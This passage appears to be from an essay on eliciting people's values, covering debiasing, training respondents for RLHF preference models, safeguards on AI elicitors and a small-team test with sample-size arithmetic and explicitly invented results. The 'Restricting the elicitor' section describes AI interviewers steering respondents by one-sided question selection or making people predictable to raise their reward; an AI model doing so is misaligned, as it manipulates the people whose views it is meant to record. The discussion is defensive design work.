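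*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) describes two ways considering the opposite could work. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may become less certain and choose something in the middle. If they're estimating the price of a car, a middle figure may well be more accurate. But if a woman firmly opposes surveillance after years of thought, moving her to the middle of the scale doesn't correct anything. A fairer version of the technique would ask everyone in one group for reasons on both sides, in random order, and compare their answers with those of a group that wasn't asked for reasons.

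### Letting people revise their answers

A review at the end lets respondents reconsider early cases in light of later ones, but its effect depends on how the pollster presents it. In the Spanish survey, people could correct their final figure if it conflicted with their earlier choices. The high starting figure led to answers about 15 percentage points higher than the low one without these corrections and about 16 points higher with them, so the corrections did not reduce the starting figure's influence.

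This is probably because the survey prompted people to match their final figure to choices that the starting figure had already influenced. A better review would show Ruth all the cases side by side and let her change any answer, including the first, without pointing out contradictions. It should also show her own words, because people tend to accept an interviewer's summary even when it is wrong. Her verdict might still depend on the path of questions she took, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a review leads people who took different paths to similar verdicts.

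### Training people how to answer

Programs that learn from people's choices have to assume something about how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the assumption instead. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour.)

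Participants compared pairs of short clips from a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One rule for comparing clips, *partial return*, favours the clip with more points. Another, *regret*, favours the clip whose moves were closer to the best available. The two rules can favour different clips, because a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may score more during the clip than one that heads straight for the goal.

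The researchers trained ten people to use partial return and ten to use regret, with practice and feedback. Each person then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both groups followed the rule they had learned more closely than an untrained group did. When people trained on this game judged clips from a different one, only the training in partial return had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Untrained people's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement. In other experiments, just rewording the question moved choices towards some of the rules, so the researchers were deliberately using an effect that pollsters try to avoid.

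Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not what people want. They could check part of this because they had taught every participant the point values and so knew what a program should learn from the choices. Training participants in regret helped a program learn a scoring rule that led to good play, but training them in partial return did not.

Nobody has a list of point values showing how much Ruth, a poll respondent, cares about each thing. Suppose she compares two police searches, one that ignored sound procedure but happened to find a bomb, and one that followed it and found nothing. She prefers the first if the pollster has taught her to judge by results, and the second if the pollster has taught her to judge the decisions. A program given the rule she used might infer the same underlying concerns from either answer. But if the city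 treats her choice as her verdict, the pollster's training has determined that verdict.

Training is easiest to defend when it only explains how to use the answer scale, such as what "no preference" means. Teaching people a rule for weighing results against decisions needs stronger safeguards. The questioner should explain the rule and its purpose, and let people reject it. Whoever interprets the answers should take the rule into account and never present the answers as untrained opinions. To test whether training changes only how people express their values, researchers could teach different rules to randomly chosen groups. If the values inferred from the groups' answers differ, either the training changed what people want or the program inferring their values is wrong about how they use the rules.

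### Restricting the elicitor

A question list fixed in advance keeps an AI from inventing slanted questions, but the AI can still make a one-sided selection from the list. To limit this, the designers could require it to present at least one case of misuse and one case of crime before asking any question about phone records. This is somewhat less efficient, because the AI has to ask questions whose answers it can already predict. It also doesn't help with considerations missing from the list.

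Designers can remove the most obvious incentive to steer people's answers by using one system to choose the questions and another to act on the answers. The system that chooses questions shouldn't have information about which answer would make the other system's job easier, and it shouldn't be rewarded more for one answer than another. Unlike the counterfactual remedy, this doesn't require predicting what people would have said on a default path. But if the question-choosing system is rewarded for accurate predictions, it may still increase its reward by making people more predictable.

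A second elicitor that asks questions along a different path can reveal some accidental steering. If two randomly chosen groups talk to different elicitors and give different answers, at least one elicitor has influenced them. Matching answers are only weak reassurance when both elicitors use the same language model, because both may leave out the same considerations.

The two elicitors could also work against each other. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes debates in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. In an interview, one elicitor could choose cases that favour storing phone records and the other cases that count against it. Ideally, each would expose anything misleading in the other's choices. The paper warns that debate could instead amplify the biases of a judge who readily accepts whatever confirms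 them. For a question about values, there may also be no independent fact that shows which side misled the interviewee. Since the last case may have extra influence, the elicitors should at least take turns going last.

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the interviewer not to lead respondents, but an AI interviewer with that instruction still shifted opinions on immigration. An auditor can check transcripts for leading questions, but a biased selection of fair questions is much harder to spot.

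### A test a small team could run

None of these safeguards shows how much influence remains. A team can measure this by sending similar groups of people down different paths. It doesn't need an AI to start, since *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people can play the part of the AI in such experiments. For phone records, the test could work like this:

1. People who disagree about the policy agree on a list of fair cases, half about misuse and half about crime. They also settle the final questions before the test begins.
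2. The team randomly assigns respondents to one of three paths. The neutral path uses eight cases from the list, alternating between misuse and crime. The reverse path uses the same cases backwards. For the third path, an elicitor picks the eight cases from the list that it expects to produce the most support for storing phone records.
3. Everyone answers the same final questions, including whether the city should store the records.
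4. Four weeks later, the team asks the final questions again, without the cases. Pew Research Center advises keeping the wording and context of a repeated question the same, so the final questions should also form a separate block in the first interview.
5. The team reports the result for each path and the range across all three.

To estimate how many people it needs, the team can use the standard formula for comparing two percentages:

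$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people on each path, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who say yes. Setting $z_\alpha$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a ten-point difference between 45% and 55%,

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.2475 + 0.2475)}{0.10^2} \approx 389$$

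Three paths therefore need 1,167 people. To compare every path with every other and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the team needs about 519 people on each path. If one in five won't return for the retest, it would need to recruit 649 for each path, or 1,947 in total. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many people.

With invented results, the team's report might look like this:

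| Path | Yes after the interview | Yes four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48% | 48% |
| Reverse | 44% | 47% |
| Chosen to favour yes | 58% | 51% |

The team would report support of 44% to 58% after the interview and 47% to 51% four weeks later. With 519 people on each path, the margin of error for a difference between two paths is about 6 points. The chosen path clearly raised support at first, but the 4-point gap between the neutral and reverse paths could be due to chance. Four weeks later, the remaining differences could all be due to chance. If the initial differences had lasted, some people might have been repeating answers they remembered.

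The test can miss an influence that all three paths share. For example, eight cases about phone records might make everyone more suspicious of the police, whatever the order. A fourth group that answered only the final questions would reveal this. Another path, chosen to favour "no" answers, would show whether steering works equally well in both directions.

The team should also check that people still respond to real differences between policies. According to the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, stated preferences tend to react too much to superficial changes in a question and too little to changes of substance. The team could tell a random half of each group that the police would need a court's approval to search the records. If a safeguard narrows the gap between paths but also stops court approval from affecting people's answers, it may only be pushing all answers towards the middle.

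### More questions or less disturbance

An elicitor learns more by asking more questions, but each question may also change the later answers. A simple model shows how these effects trade off. Suppose an elicitor averages a person's answers to $n$ similar questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each question pushes all later answers $d$ points in the same direction. The expected squared error of the average is then

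$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \left(\frac{d\,(n-1)}{2}\right)^2$$

As the number of questions grows, the random error shrinks because individual errors cancel out, but the error from the questions' influence grows because the pushes add up. If the random error in each answer has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 points and each question pushes later answers by 1 point, the total error is smallest with ten questions. If the push is 2 points, it is smallest with six. A program that stops only when another question would add little information doesn't account for these pushes, so it may ask too many questions.

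The model may overestimate error in balanced interviews, where some pushes could cancel out. It also counts every push as an error, even when Ruth learns of a real risk from a case.

A survey of a city can avoid much of the trade-off by giving each person only a few questions. If 1,000 people each answer five questions from a pool of 100, every question gets 50 answers and nobody sits through a long interview. The elicitor can learn what residents think on average this way, but little about Ruth. To learn about her, it could ask the most important question first and record her answer before introducing other cases. It could also spread the questions over several weeks, which would help only if the influence of earlier questions fades between interviews.
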